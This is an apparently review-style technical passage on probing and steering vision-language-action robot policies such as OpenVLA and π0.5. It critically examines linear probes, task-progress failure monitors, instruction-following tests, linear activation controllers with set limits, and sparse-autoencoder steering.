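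No one has yet reported using CTRL-STEER on a physical arm. The learned controller lengthens each step only from 0.19 to 0.21 seconds, so computing time is not an obstacle. Training is harder because each task needs its own controller. A rollout in the LIBERO experiments can last 900 steps, so each failed attempt would take about three minutes of robot time at that pace.

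## Linear probes for object positions, instructed targets and task progress

Häon and colleagues found their neurons using the model's weights, without robot data. Training a linear probe requires recordings of a robot at work, with a label for each moment, such as the position of the cup. Linear probes take little compute to train and often score highly, but some of those scores come from tests that are too easy. Even a high score on a good test doesn't show that the model uses the information.

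### How to train and test a probe

The recordings come from demonstrations or from the policy's own rollouts. At each time step the researcher saves one layer's activations, and most studies average them over the token positions into a single vector $h$. For a quantity such as height, researchers usually fit the probe by least squares with a penalty on large weights. For a yes-or-no fact such as "the gripper holds the bowl", a sigmoid function turns the probe's output $w \cdot h + b$ into a probability:

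$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

The usual score for a quantity is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Only recordings that played no part in the fitting count. OpenVLA's activations have 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 moments exactly, even a random one.

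Neighbouring frames are the most common source of inflated probe scores. Consecutive camera images barely differ, so a random split of the frames puts near-copies of the test data into the training data. Assigning each whole episode to either the training set or the test set prevents this. *AdaPolicy* (2026), which probes for the future positions of objects, trains on 30 episodes of a block-stacking task and tests on 20 others. Splitting by episode doesn't help much if all episodes look alike. In LIBERO, the layout of the scene often reveals the task, so a probe for "the bowl is left of the plate" may only identify which of ten scenes is shown. Testing on scenes or tasks absent from training guards against this.

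Some labels are also too easy to predict. If a statement is true in 3% of frames, a probe that always predicts "no" is 97% accurate. The same probe scores 50% on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on true cases and the accuracy on false ones. *PAIR* (2026) uses this measure and splits the data by whole trajectories. Predicting where an object will be is trivial while the object stands still, so *AdaPolicy* removes those stretches.

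Two further controls each require fitting a second probe. The first fits it to shuffled labels, which should reduce the score to chance. If the score stays above chance, the probe is overfitting. This control doesn't detect leakage between frames, because shuffling also removes the similarity between the labels of neighbouring frames. The second control fits a probe to a simpler input, such as the image embeddings before the first transformer layer. Comparing its score with the original probe's shows how much the VLA model's processing adds.

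### Object relations and future images in OpenVLA

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenVLA's activations contain facts that a rule-based system could use. They recorded 50 successful episodes, five for each LIBERO-Spatial task, and wrote detector functions to label which statements were true in each frame. Of these statements, 224 were about objects, such as "bowl 1 is on the plate", and 12 were about the action, such as "bowl 1 is in the gripper" or "the arm should move towards the plate". They trained one probe for each group of statements at each of 33 layers, counting the embeddings as layer 0. Accuracy was above 90% in most layers.

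Lu and colleagues split the data by episode and dropped every label that was true in less than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames. A constant answer is still 95% accurate for a label that is true 5% of the time, so 90% accuracy may be no better than a constant answer for some labels. Probes on layer 0 did clearly worse. Since a probe can learn how common each label is at any layer, the later layers must provide some further information. Lu and colleagues warn that their scenes made probing easy, because only the two black bowls change place between tasks and the robot always puts a bowl on the same plate. They had expected object relations to be clearest in early layers and actions in later ones, but the scores were high throughout, and they suspect that the uniform scenes hid any difference.

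Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, chose a harder target. A probe that recovers the present scene proves little, because the camera image is an input. They asked whether the activations predict how the scene will change. With $e_t$ as the average embedding of the image patches at time $t$, the target was

$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t$$

for $K$ of 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps. The data were 400 LIBERO episodes, about 67,000 steps. The best probes reached a test $R^2$ of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step ahead, depending on the suite, and 0.52 to 0.67 for thirty. Changes over a single step are mostly noise, which explains the low scores there. Small neural networks never did significantly better than linear probes, and the middle layers generally gave better predictions than the late ones.

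Probes on the activations outperformed probes on the embeddings in every comparison, and Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains a model of how its environment changes. However, their comparison favours the activations, because they took the best result from probes at four layers, and some of those probes also received the embeddings. At 10 and 30 steps, the best result always came from one of these combined probes. They also tested 123 probes against shuffled labels, and all passed, which rules out chance but not simpler explanations.

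One simpler explanation is that the activations encode the movement the arm is about to make. The arm's movement causes most of the change in the image, so a probe could predict $\Delta e$ from the planned movement without any general model of the environment. Fine-tuning on LIBERO should make the model better at these tasks, yet it narrowed the gap between activations and embeddings, which would be surprising if the gap measured knowledge the tasks require.

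*ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a nonlinear probe with four hidden layers to predict the 3D coordinates of several objects from layer 8 of OpenVLA-OFT. The probe divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid, because averaging over the whole image would blur the objects' locations. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 50,000 moments from simulated rollouts. They report that its predictions stay accurate when the scene differs from training, even while the arm repeats a memorised path and closes its gripper on empty air. A network of that size can compute positions from visual features itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the model's own processing than a linear probe's would be.

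Zhang and colleagues use the probe's readings to detect missed grasps and push the arm away from places where it has failed repeatedly. This raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 69.6% to 74.1% on LIBERO-plus, a version of LIBERO with altered lighting, cameras and starting positions. The gripper's sensors and a set of hand-written rules also contributed to the gain. The probe supplies a position that the policy apparently had available but did not act on.

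### Task progress in π0.5

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, read how far a task has advanced. Their labels cost nothing. In a successful trajectory of length $T$, they label each step with the share of time remaining,

$$\zeta_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T},$$

and fit a linear probe to the averaged activations of π0.5's backbone. During a new rollout, they compare the probe's output with the value expected for an average success of length $\mu_T$:

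$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right).$$

Suppose successful runs take 200 steps on average. The expected probe output at step 100 is then 0.5. If the probe outputs 0.8, the task is 0.3 behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm once this gap passes a threshold.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 successful trajectories from six tasks in VLABench, a simulated benchmark, and tested it on 600 rollouts, half of them failures. $R^2$ was 0.83 on the successful rollouts. The same procedure on the original PaliGemma gave 0.69, so much of the progress signal is present in a model that never trained on robot movements. They attribute the rest to action training, but familiarity with the simulator could also explain it, since π0.5 had trained on 5,000 trajectories from VLABench and PaliGemma on none. Robometer, a vision-language model for judging robot videos,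 improved from 0.63 to 0.76 after fine-tuning on 600 of those trajectories.

Failure detection is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so chance is 0.5. The probe reached 0.909 for whole rollouts, close to the 0.930 of the best monitor trained on labelled failures, and each reading takes only 0.026 milliseconds. For single moments it reached 0.788, below two monitors that use camera images alone (0.857 and 0.850). On tasks absent from their training, those two monitors scored only 0.667 and 0.661 for whole rollouts, while the probe still scored 0.900.

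The formula may account for part of this. A probe that always output 0.5 would score 0 at step 100 and 1.5 at step 400, because the expected value keeps falling. Failed rollouts tend to run until the time limit, and the whole-rollout test uses the highest score reached. Elapsed time alone could therefore separate many failures from successes, including on new tasks. The evaluation lacks a baseline monitor that uses only elapsed time. PaliGemma's probe was clearly worse at predicting progress but still reached an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.93 for π0.5 in the same comparison. Detection also came late. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the monitor had caught 19% of failures halfway through the episode and 64% by the end.

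The physical tests used π0.5 on a Franka arm with DROID cameras, fine-tuned on six tasks, with 20 rollouts per task. For single moments, the AUROC ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where the monitor rated successes as more suspicious than failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. They report an overall score of 0.78, the highest of all monitors, but the six task scores average 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.76, instead of the printed 0.69, for a rival monitor that looks for unusual activations and also uses no failure examples. When they trained on three tasks and tested on the other three, the progress probe had a clearer lead, scoring 0.81 against 0.69 for that rival. The signal therefore carries over to real hardware, but its advantage over other monitors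 is uncertain.

### Visual history in frozen policies

Some robot policies also receive an earlier camera image, which should help when the arm hides an object. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) examined what such policies do with that image. They studied two versions of Octo, with 27 and 93 million parameters, both far smaller than OpenVLA, and CronusVLA, which has half a billion. They used 250 pairs of successive images from a real-robot dataset and left the models' weights unchanged.

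A probe on the smaller Octo's activations for the earlier image recovered the earlier scene with an $R^2$ of 0.39. That looks like memory, but two successive images are nearly the same. Liao and Cao therefore predicted the earlier scene $s_{t-1}$ from the current image and trained a second probe on whatever this prediction missed:

$$r = s_{t-1} - \hat s_{t-1\mid t}.$$

Across 81 versions of the probe, the best $R^2$ for this remainder was 0.019. The larger Octo reached 0.015 and CronusVLA −0.011. Nearly everything the first probe had found was also in the current image. The control covers only scene information that a linear probe can decode, so the models could still store more abstract information about the past, such as which step of the task is complete.

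To test whether Octo uses this information, they overwrote the earlier image's activations with those from another episode and measured how much the predicted movement changed, after subtracting the random variation in Octo's diffusion output. On a scale where 1 means full influence, the effect in the smaller Octo was 0.36 at layer 0, 0.09 at layer 4, 0.05 at layer 6 and zero at the last layer. The probe's $R^2$ stayed above 0.30 at every layer, so the earlier scene was still decodable at the last layer even though overwriting it there had no effect. Blocking attention to the earlier image gave a similar result. The effect dropped sharply at layer 6, and a small effect remained after it.

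When Liao and Cao blacked out the current image, the effect rose to 0.48 at layer 0 and 0.14 at layer 4, but did not rise from layer 6 on. They conclude that Octo uses the earlier image only as a fallback when the current one fails. But the earlier image already had an influence of 0.36 with the current image intact, so their results support only the weaker claim that the blackout increases Octo's reliance on it. In CronusVLA, the same blackout reduced the influence from 0.050 to 0.036, so the fallback pattern is not general. No robot executed any of these movements, so it is unclear whether the differences would matter in closed loop.

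### Naming a different object in the same scene

Changing only one input gives a more direct test. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene and the robot's starting position the same and changed only the object named in the instruction, for instance from "ketchup" to "milk". The new object was always visible and within reach. They used the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, with six possible targets each, and six real scenes. The table shows which object the arm approached and how often it completed the task with that object.

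| Setting and model | Approached new object | Completed with new object | Approached original object | Completed with original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object, π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO-Object, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The failure is as severe on the physical robot as in simulation, but the instruction still affects the models' behavior. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success from 98.2% to 64.9% on the original LIBERO-Object tasks and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. The LIBERO-Goal tasks require the instruction, but each LIBERO-Object scene has a single target in training, so the image alone is enough to identify it. The experiment therefore tests instruction following where training provided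 the least incentive to learn it.

Jiang and colleagues then probed for the named object. They averaged the activations over the words of the instruction and fitted a ridge regression, with 60 combinations of scene and target for LIBERO and 36 for the real robot. On held-out combinations, the probe identified the named object almost perfectly in both models, before and after fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, because the probe's input includes the positions where the object's name, such as "milk", enters the model, and the residual stream carries that word forward unless some layer removes it. A probe on the word embeddings would probably do just as well. The result shows that the model retains the word, but not that it links the word to the milk carton in the image.

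Other measurements hint at where the link fails. The instruction supplies 26% to 28% of the input to π0.5's action expert on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot, by a measure based on attention. In one example, the attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, which the arm then grasped. Fine-tuning also reduced the share of variation in the instruction activations that followed the named object and increased the share that followed the scene. Jiang and colleagues note that none of this establishes a cause.

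### Why decodability does not show use

The argument from this experiment has four steps:

1. A linear probe recovers the named object from π0.5's activations almost perfectly.
2. If that information decided which object the arm goes to, naming a different object would send the arm there.
3. In the same scenes, the arm approached the newly named object in 13% of rollouts and the original one in 86.5%.
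4. So a model's activations can contain information that does not decide its behaviour.

A high probe score does not prove that a model uses the information the probe recovers. Suppose a model has only two activations, one representing the scene and the other the named object, and the next layer computes the arm's movement from the first alone. A probe on the second activation would identify the named object perfectly, but changing that activation would not affect the movement. Fitting a probe shows only that some linear function can recover the information, while the later layers apply their own functions. Grant and colleagues found a similar gap in π0.5, where a probe can distinguish between prompts that hardly affect behaviour.

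The conclusion is narrower than "the model doesn't use the instruction". The named object might influence the choice and lose to a stronger influence from the scene. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, argue for this in world-action models, robot policies built on video generators that predict future images along with movements. For a scene with objects A and B, they recorded the activations at both objects' image patches under an instruction for each. If $\Delta_A$ is the activation at A minus the activation at B when the instruction names A, and $\Delta_B$ is the same difference when it names B, then

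$$I = \frac{\Delta_A - \Delta_B}{2}$$

cancels the appearance of the objects and the model's habitual preference, and leaves the part that follows the instruction. They added this vector, multiplied by 32, to the patches of the named object in a model called OpenWAM. Its success rate at picking up newly named objects in LIBERO scenes rose from 3.8% to 53.0%, with no retraining. Shifting the habitual preference towards the named object worked about as well, at 50.8%.

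This is evidence, though not conclusive, that the instruction signal can control the arm once it is strong enough. The intervention also marks the target's location, and any large enough vector on one object's patches might attract the arm, whatever it encodes. A random vector of equal length on the same patches would test that. At layer 8 the average $I$ had a length of 3.4, against 26.1 for the part that includes the habitual preference, so multiplying $I$ by 32 gives a length of about 109.

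Ji and colleagues also show that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on where it reads. They used a probe to classify whether each image patch belonged to the object named in the instruction. In a world-action model that ignored instructions, the probe's balanced accuracy averaged 51.5% over layers and positions, barely above chance. After the model was trained on scenes where different instructions required different actions, the average was 77.5%. Near-chance decoding from the object patches is compatible with near-perfect decoding from the instruction's words, and it better fits a failure to follow instructions. However, the two results come from different types of model, and nobody has yet reported the patch-level test for π0.5 or GR00T N1.7.

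Using the probe as a training target helped more than intervening directly. Ji and colleagues retrained OpenWAM so that a linear function could pick out the named object at the image patches, then discarded the function. Success on all the LIBERO tasks with new targets rose from 5.1% to 65.1%, and the length of $I$ at layer 8 grew from 3.4 to 14.1. On a two-armed physical robot, three models retrained this way pressed a green or blue button correctly in all ten trials each, although every demonstration showed the red one. Without the extra training, two of the models never succeeded and the third succeeded in 40% of trials. The vector addition has only simulated results.

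A low probe score can also be misleading. *LCLA* (2026) describes a navigation policy that replaces privileged information about the goal and obstacles with an estimate made from images. Linear probes recovered the goal's position perfectly from the privileged information, but their $R^2$ was near zero on the estimate. Yet given the two inputs in turn, the same action network steered in the same direction 84.3% of the time. The estimate evidently contains much of what the network needs, in a form that the probe for goal coordinates doesn't detect.

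## Keeping behaviour within set limits with linear observers and controllers

A researcher can also use a probe's reading to decide how strongly to steer. On each pass through π0.5's backbone, Buurmeijer and colleagues read a property of the robot's behaviour from the activations and compare it with limits the user has set. They intervene only when the reading is outside those limits, adding just enough of the probe's direction to bring it back to the nearest limit. Häon and colleagues clamp their chosen neurons at the same strength whether or not the arm already behaves as wanted.

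The method comes from research on text generation, where *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) used it to keep the toxicity, sentiment or language of the output within a chosen range. The paper uses "steering" for pushing activations towards a goal and "control" for methods that guarantee a result within stated bounds. Its guarantee applies to the activations, so a robot's movements may still break the limit.

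### Observability and controllability

In control theory, a system is observable if measurements of its output reveal its internal state, and controllable if inputs can bring it to any state. Buurmeijer and colleagues adapt both terms to VLA models. They start from a behavioural property $\xi$, which assigns a value to a trajectory $\tau$ (the sequence of inputs and actions in a rollout). The value can be a measurement, such as the gripper's height at one moment, or a label that a person assigns after watching the rollout, such as "grasped by the handle".

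Let $X_\ell$ be the activations at layer $\ell$, with one row per token, and let $x_\ell$ be the average of the rows. The property is observable at that layer if a single function $f$ gives its value for every input:

$$f(x_\ell) = \xi(\tau).$$

It is controllable to a target set $C$ if there is a single function $g$ such that replacing $X_\ell$ with $g(X_\ell)$ always produces a trajectory $\tilde\tau$ with

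$$\xi(\tilde\tau) \in C.$$

Neither condition holds exactly in practice. Buurmeijer and colleagues use a probe's accuracy to measure how close a property is to being observable, and the share of rollouts that end in the target set to measure how close it is to being controllable.

An observer can sometimes read a property from the activations that a controller can't change, and the reverse is also possible. Both abilities also depend on timing. Before the arm approaches a mug, the activations may not yet show which part it will grasp, and once the gripper has closed, no intervention can undo the choice.

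### The smallest change that reaches the target

The probe is linear, with the estimate

$$\hat\xi = W \cdot x + b.$$

Suppose this estimate is too low. The controller needs the shortest vector $u$ that raises it to the lower limit. Any $u$ consists of a part along $W$ and a part at right angles to $W$. The part at right angles makes $u$ longer without affecting the reading, so the shortest solution has the form $u = cW$. Adding $cW$ raises the reading by $c\,\lVert W \rVert^2$, and setting this equal to the gap gives

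$$u = (\xi_{\text{target}} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2}.$$

When the estimate is too high, the target is the upper limit and the same formula gives a vector pointing the other way.

For example, let $W = (0.3, 0.4)$, with an estimate of 0.05 and a target of 0.20. The squared length of $W$ is $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$, and the gap is 0.15. The change is therefore

$$u = \frac{0.15}{0.25}\,(0.3, 0.4) = (0.18, 0.24),$$

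which raises the reading by $0.3 \cdot 0.18 + 0.4 \cdot 0.24 = 0.15$, as required. Its length is 0.3. Changing only the first activation would take a change of 0.5, and changing only the second would take 0.375.

This is ordinary activation steering along the probe's direction, with a strength of $\alpha = (\xi_{\text{target}} - \hat\xi)/\lVert W \rVert$ that the controller recalculates on every pass. The strength is divided by $\lVert W \rVert$, so a probe with small weights causes large interventions. With $W = (0.03, 0.04)$, closing the same gap would take a change of length 3. Researchers often penalize large weights when fitting probes, which can therefore make the steering stronger.

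For yes-or-no properties, the probe outputs a probability. Cheng and Amo Alonso convert the desired probability $p$ into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and use the result as the target. The target is 2.2 for a probability of 90% and 4.6 for 99%, so requesting near-certainty leads to a much larger change to the activations.

The formula finds the smallest change at a single layer. Computing the smallest combination of changes across several layers would be much harder, because each change affects all later layers. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore solve each layer separately. A change at one layer is often too weak. When they switched an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from English to Spanish, intervening at one middle layer gave an average probability of 0.78 that the output was Spanish. Intervening at every layer from the eighth onwards gave 0.99.

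### Why every token gets the same change

The probe reads an average over all $N$ tokens, so the controller has to shift that average by $u$. It could change one token a lot or every token a little. If $\delta_j$ is the change at token $j$, the changes must add up to $Nu$, and Buurmeijer and colleagues show that their total size is

$$\sum_j \lVert \delta_j \rVert^2 = N \lVert u \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert \delta_j - u \rVert^2.$$

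The last sum is zero only if every $\delta_j$ equals $u$, so adding $u$ to every token shifts the average with the smallest total squared length. With four tokens and the $u$ from the example, that total is $4 \cdot 0.09 = 0.36$. Changing only one token would require adding $4u$ to it, which has a squared length of 1.44.

The smallest shift of the average isn't necessarily the gentlest way to change the movement. The action expert attends to some tokens more than others, so the same vector may have much more effect at image patches that show a mug than at those that show the table. Ji and colleagues changed only the patches of the object they wanted the robot to pick up. Two sets of activations with the same average can also lead to different movements. Buurmeijer and colleagues acknowledge this and use the average only as a summary.

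### Probe scores in four models

Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted probes to OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, using recordings from LIBERO, DROID and BridgeData V2, another collection of real robot demonstrations. The $R^2$ for positions was between 0.81 and 1.00, but scores for actions were lower and depended on the dataset. π0.5 had the highest average on both LIBERO and DROID.

The position scores are less impressive for π0.5 than for OpenVLA because π0.5 receives the robot's joint angles as text, so a probe on its backbone may largely recover an input. OpenVLA must infer the arm's position from the camera image. Lower scores for actions are expected in any case, because two operators can move differently from the same starting point and no probe can predict which of them made the recording.

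Buurmeijer and colleagues drew a stronger contrast between the two models in an earlier version of the paper. Their ICML 2026 abstract described action-related properties as poorly separable in OpenVLA and accurately recoverable in π0.5, and attributed the difference to the models' designs. But that version tested OpenVLA on BridgeData V2 and π0.5 on LIBERO, so the dataset could equally have caused the difference. The latest version tests more combinations of model and dataset, and finds usable action information in both types of model.

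The earlier version also tested whether the probes' directions affect the output by adding an offset of varying strength along them, one layer at a time. In π0.5, the predicted wrist rotation and gripper movement changed smoothly as the strength increased. In OpenVLA, the rotation did not change reliably with strength, and the gripper movement followed it less cleanly than in π0.5. The same offset usually had less effect in later layers, where activations have larger norms and a fixed change is proportionally smaller.

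### Limits on height, speed and the gripper

In its first closed-loop tests, the team ran π0.5 on the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, with ten rollouts per task for each method. The controller had to keep the gripper open or closed, keep the arm above or below its starting height, or hold its speed within a range. It met the gripper and height limits almost perfectly. Task success was above 90% with the gripper limits and dropped modestly with the height limits. The controller slowed the arm reliably but was less accurate at speeding it up, which the team attributes to a lack of fast movements in the training data. Häon and colleagues had seen the same imbalance with value vectors.

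The height limit applied only to the first 15 steps, so that the robot could still finish the task afterwards. The tests therefore do not show that the robot can complete a whole task under the limit.

The latest version requires a lift of less than 10 centimetres in one condition and more than 20 in another. It compares the controller with prompting, value vectors and two methods that act directly on the movements. Rejection sampling generates several candidate movements and discards those that break the limit, while action clipping cuts off any movement that would take the arm past it.

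Buurmeijer and colleagues report that their controller satisfied limits more often than the unmodified policy while preserving task performance. Value vectors had worked only for the low limit. Clipping the robot's movements also does well on the lift limits, which weakens the case for using activations for this task. A robot's software has the gripper's position and the size of its next movement, so it can enforce a height limit directly, without probes or labelled data. Clipping also acts on the movement itself, whereas the controller acts on an estimate made from the model's activations. Activation steering could still have an advantage if clipping holds the arm at the height limit while the model keeps outputting upward movements. Changing the activations might instead lead the model to a different path.

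The controller needs one matrix multiplication per pass and adds about 1% to computation time, while rejection sampling has to generate additional movements.

### Choosing a grasp or an object

Clipping is much less useful when the requirement concerns which part of an object the robot holds, or which object it picks up. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested four such choices with π0.5. In a simulated LIBERO-Goal scene, the robot should hold a wine bottle at its base, which is more stable than holding the top. The other three tests used a physical arm on the DROID platform. The robot had to pick up a mug of coffee by the handle, because gripping the rim puts a finger in the coffee. It also had to choose a banana over a metal fork for a blender, and a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven.

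| Preferred choice | Rollouts per method | Unmodified π0.5 | Prompting | Value vectors | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by the base (simulated) | 100 | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Mug by the handle (physical) | 50 | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not fork (physical) | 50 | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl, not plastic (physical) | 50 | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are some of the best results for steering on a physical robot. The samples are five times as large as those in the UR5 experiments, and the robot carried out the steered movements. The gain was 60 percentage points for the physical mug, compared with 45 for the simulated bottle. With 50 rollouts, the 95% confidence interval for the controller's 74% runs from about 60% to 84%, just above the interval for prompting, which ends at about 60%.

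The two scores of 100% for choosing the safe object each come from 50 rollouts, so a true error rate of up to 7% is still plausible. In the oven test, value vectors led to the glass bowl in 47 of 50 rollouts, and a difference of three rollouts could easily be chance. The advantage over value vectors is clear for the banana, where they succeeded in only 32 of 50. On the wine bottle, value vectors did worse than no intervention, so a neuron whose words match the requirement doesn't necessarily push behaviour in the right direction.

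In the blender and oven tests, a rollout counted as successful if the robot successfully handled the object it had selected. Buurmeijer and colleagues did not evaluate whether it completed the rest of the task, so the results don't show how often the banana reached the blender or the bowl reached the oven. Every method succeeded at handling the selected object and could pick up the mug, so steering at least did not make the robot worse at grasping.

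In all four tests, the unmodified model already made the preferred choice some of the time. The controller made it do so more often, much as the "low" neurons probably selected among demonstrated paths. It has not been shown to produce a grasp that π0.5 never attempts. The grasp and object tests also did not include a comparison with a random vector of the same length or a run with the direction reversed. If the probe's direction represents the choice between the banana and the fork, reversing it should make the robot choose the fork.

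### What the guarantee covers

The formula guarantees that the probe's reading ends up within the limits, but in the mug test the robot still grasped the rim in 26% of rollouts. Buurmeijer and colleagues do not claim that the method guarantees safety, and they suggest combining the controller with a filter that checks the movements themselves.

Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that extending the guarantee to the output would require the probe to give exactly the value that the rest of the model produces, at every point in activation space. They note that this rarely holds. Researchers fit a probe to activations from normal operation, and steering moves the activations away from those. In their text experiments, stricter limits steadily reduced toxic and negative text, but even the strictest did not eliminate it.

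A probe can also become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. When Cheng and Amo Alonso steered a small Gemma model towards Spanish, the average probability of Spanish was 0.91 on familiar kinds of text, 0.61 on proceedings of the European Parliament and 0.29 on computer code. The probability fell much less in Llama and Mistral models. Steering a robot can itself create unfamiliar inputs, because an arm held unusually low produces camera images that may be missing from the probe's training data. The earlier version of the robot paper therefore assumes that the inputs stay similar to that data throughout the rollout.

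The linear controller also has few opportunities to correct errors, because it takes one reading and makes one correction per action chunk. It compares the target with the probe's estimate, so a constant error in the estimate can persist throughout the rollout. The PID controller in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* instead compares the target with the arm's measured height or speed.

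Collecting labels is the main practical difficulty. The robot's sensors record positions automatically, but someone has to record whether each rollout ended with a handle grasp or a rim grasp. Cheng and Amo Alonso found that a toxicity probe stayed reasonably accurate when they reduced its training data from about 24,000 texts to 250, but collecting 250 labelled rollouts on a robot takes far longer than collecting 250 texts. Hundreds of frames from one rollout can't replace separate rollouts, because they all share the same grasp label. A laboratory with many recordings of handle grasps could also fine-tune the model on them, but steering avoids that training run and lets the user change the limit at any time.

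### An accurate estimate and a useful direction

The controller uses $W$ to compute the estimate that determines how much to change the activations, and also to set the direction of the change. Erramilli (2026) argues in *ObserverBench* that researchers should test the estimate and the direction separately, because $W$ can give an accurate estimate but an unhelpful direction.

Even if a probe predicts the gripper's current height with an $R^2$ of 1.00, steering along its direction could either raise or lower the arm. The direction captures how activations differ between high and low gripper positions. Pushing activations towards "high" might raise the arm if the model represents planned height in the same way, but it might instead make the model respond as if the gripper were already high, and lower it.

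Erramilli derives a formula for the error that remains after steering, assuming that both the estimate and the true value change linearly with the activations. For a controller that closes the whole gap in one step, it reduces to

$$e = (1 - g)\,\hat e - m.$$

Here $\hat e$ is the gap between the target and the first reading, and $m$ is the true value minus that reading. The number $g$ is the change in the true value for each unit of change in the reading. It is 1 for a perfect direction, 0 for a direction that has no effect on the true value, and negative for a direction that moves the value the wrong way.

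In the earlier example, the reading rises from 0.05 to 0.20, so $\hat e = 0.15$. Suppose the true value starts at 0.07, so $m = 0.02$, and that $g = 0.4$. The remaining error is $0.6 \cdot 0.15 - 0.02 = 0.07$, and the true value ends at 0.13. With $g = -0.4$, the true value falls from 0.07 to 0.01. The reading is 0.20 in both cases, so the controller makes no further correction.

The formula also shows why a probe's overall score is a poor guide to how well it steers. For a given intervention, the estimate only has to be correct at the starting point and along the direction in which the controller moves the activations. An action probe with a modest $R^2$ could therefore steer better than a nearly perfect position probe.

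Real models are not linear, so Erramilli tested the general formula on 12 small Transformers, each with two layers. The controller changed the activations after the first layer in up to 15 small steps, and the second layer processed the result. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual final errors and had the correct sign in 96% of cases. This supports the formula for small networks with a known target, but a VLA model has many more layers, and its movements change its next input.

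Another experiment mixed estimates and directions from two observers. The target depended on two inputs and on whether both were present together. The simple observer used only the separate inputs, while the richer one also used their combination. The tracking error was 2.63 when both the estimate and the direction came from the simple observer, and 1.87 (29% lower) when both came from the richer one. Combining the richer estimate with the simple direction raised the error to 3.67. The mixed combinations were unstable in 10 of the 12 models, so Erramilli credits the improvement to the richer estimate and direction together and does not rank the estimates on their own.

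In OpenVLA-OFT, the probe's direction may have a different number of entries from the activations being steered. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a probe whose direction is in a different space from the activations that enter the action head, the small network that produces the movements. To steer with it, researchers must first use the head's derivatives to convert it into a direction in the head's input space. For example, if the head doubles its first input and reverses the sign of its second, a direction of $(1, 1)$ at the output becomes $(2, -1)$ at the input. Buurmeijer and colleagues avoid the size mismatch because their probe reads the same activations that they change. But $W$ contains no information about what later layers do with the change, so it may still be far from the direction that affects the movement most.

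The mug experiment doesn't separate the effect of the estimate from that of the direction either. The linear controller and the value vectors differ in both the direction of the change and the rule that sets its strength, so either could explain the rise from 38% to 74%. The earlier version of the paper compared fixed and adjustable strength along $W$, but measured only their effect on the probe's readings at layer 9. Repeating that comparison with the physical mug would show whether adjusting the strength improves the grasp more than a fixed strength along the same direction.

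## General and memorised features found by sparse autoencoders in π0.5

Unlike the linear controller, sparse autoencoders do not need labelled properties. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained them on π0.5 in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. Some features were active during grasping or carrying in nearly every episode, but the team classified the large majority of features as memories of particular training episodes. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, contains this classification and the simulated steering tests, and a later version adds tests on DROID hardware.

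### Borrowing an autoencoder from a text model

In *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions* (2025), Khan, Boskov and colleagues had steered a VLA model with sparse features. Their policy resembled Magma, a multimodal model for AI agents, and contained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used an existing autoencoder trained on Llama 3's activations at layer 25.

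To find a direction for opening the gripper, they collected pairs of inputs with similar scenes and prompts, one leading to an open gripper and the other to a closed one. They encoded both activations as sparse codes, $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$, and averaged the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i^+ - z_i^-).$$

They left out sparse features that were rarely active or often active in both inputs. During a rollout, they encoded the current activation, added $\alpha v$ to the code, decoded the result and replaced the original activation with it.

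The gripper then stayed open longer in a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate. One sparse feature, number 4909, contributed much of the effect. Strengthening it alone also changed many other features, so the borrowed dictionary did not isolate the gripper cleanly. Khan and colleagues measured how long the gripper stayed open but not whether the carrot reached the plate, which requires the gripper to close.

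The method also changes the activations in a second way. If $R$ is the original activation, $\hat R$ the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and $W_{\text{dec}}$ the decoder, the total change is

$$\Delta R = (\hat R - R) + \alpha W_{\text{dec}}\, v.$$

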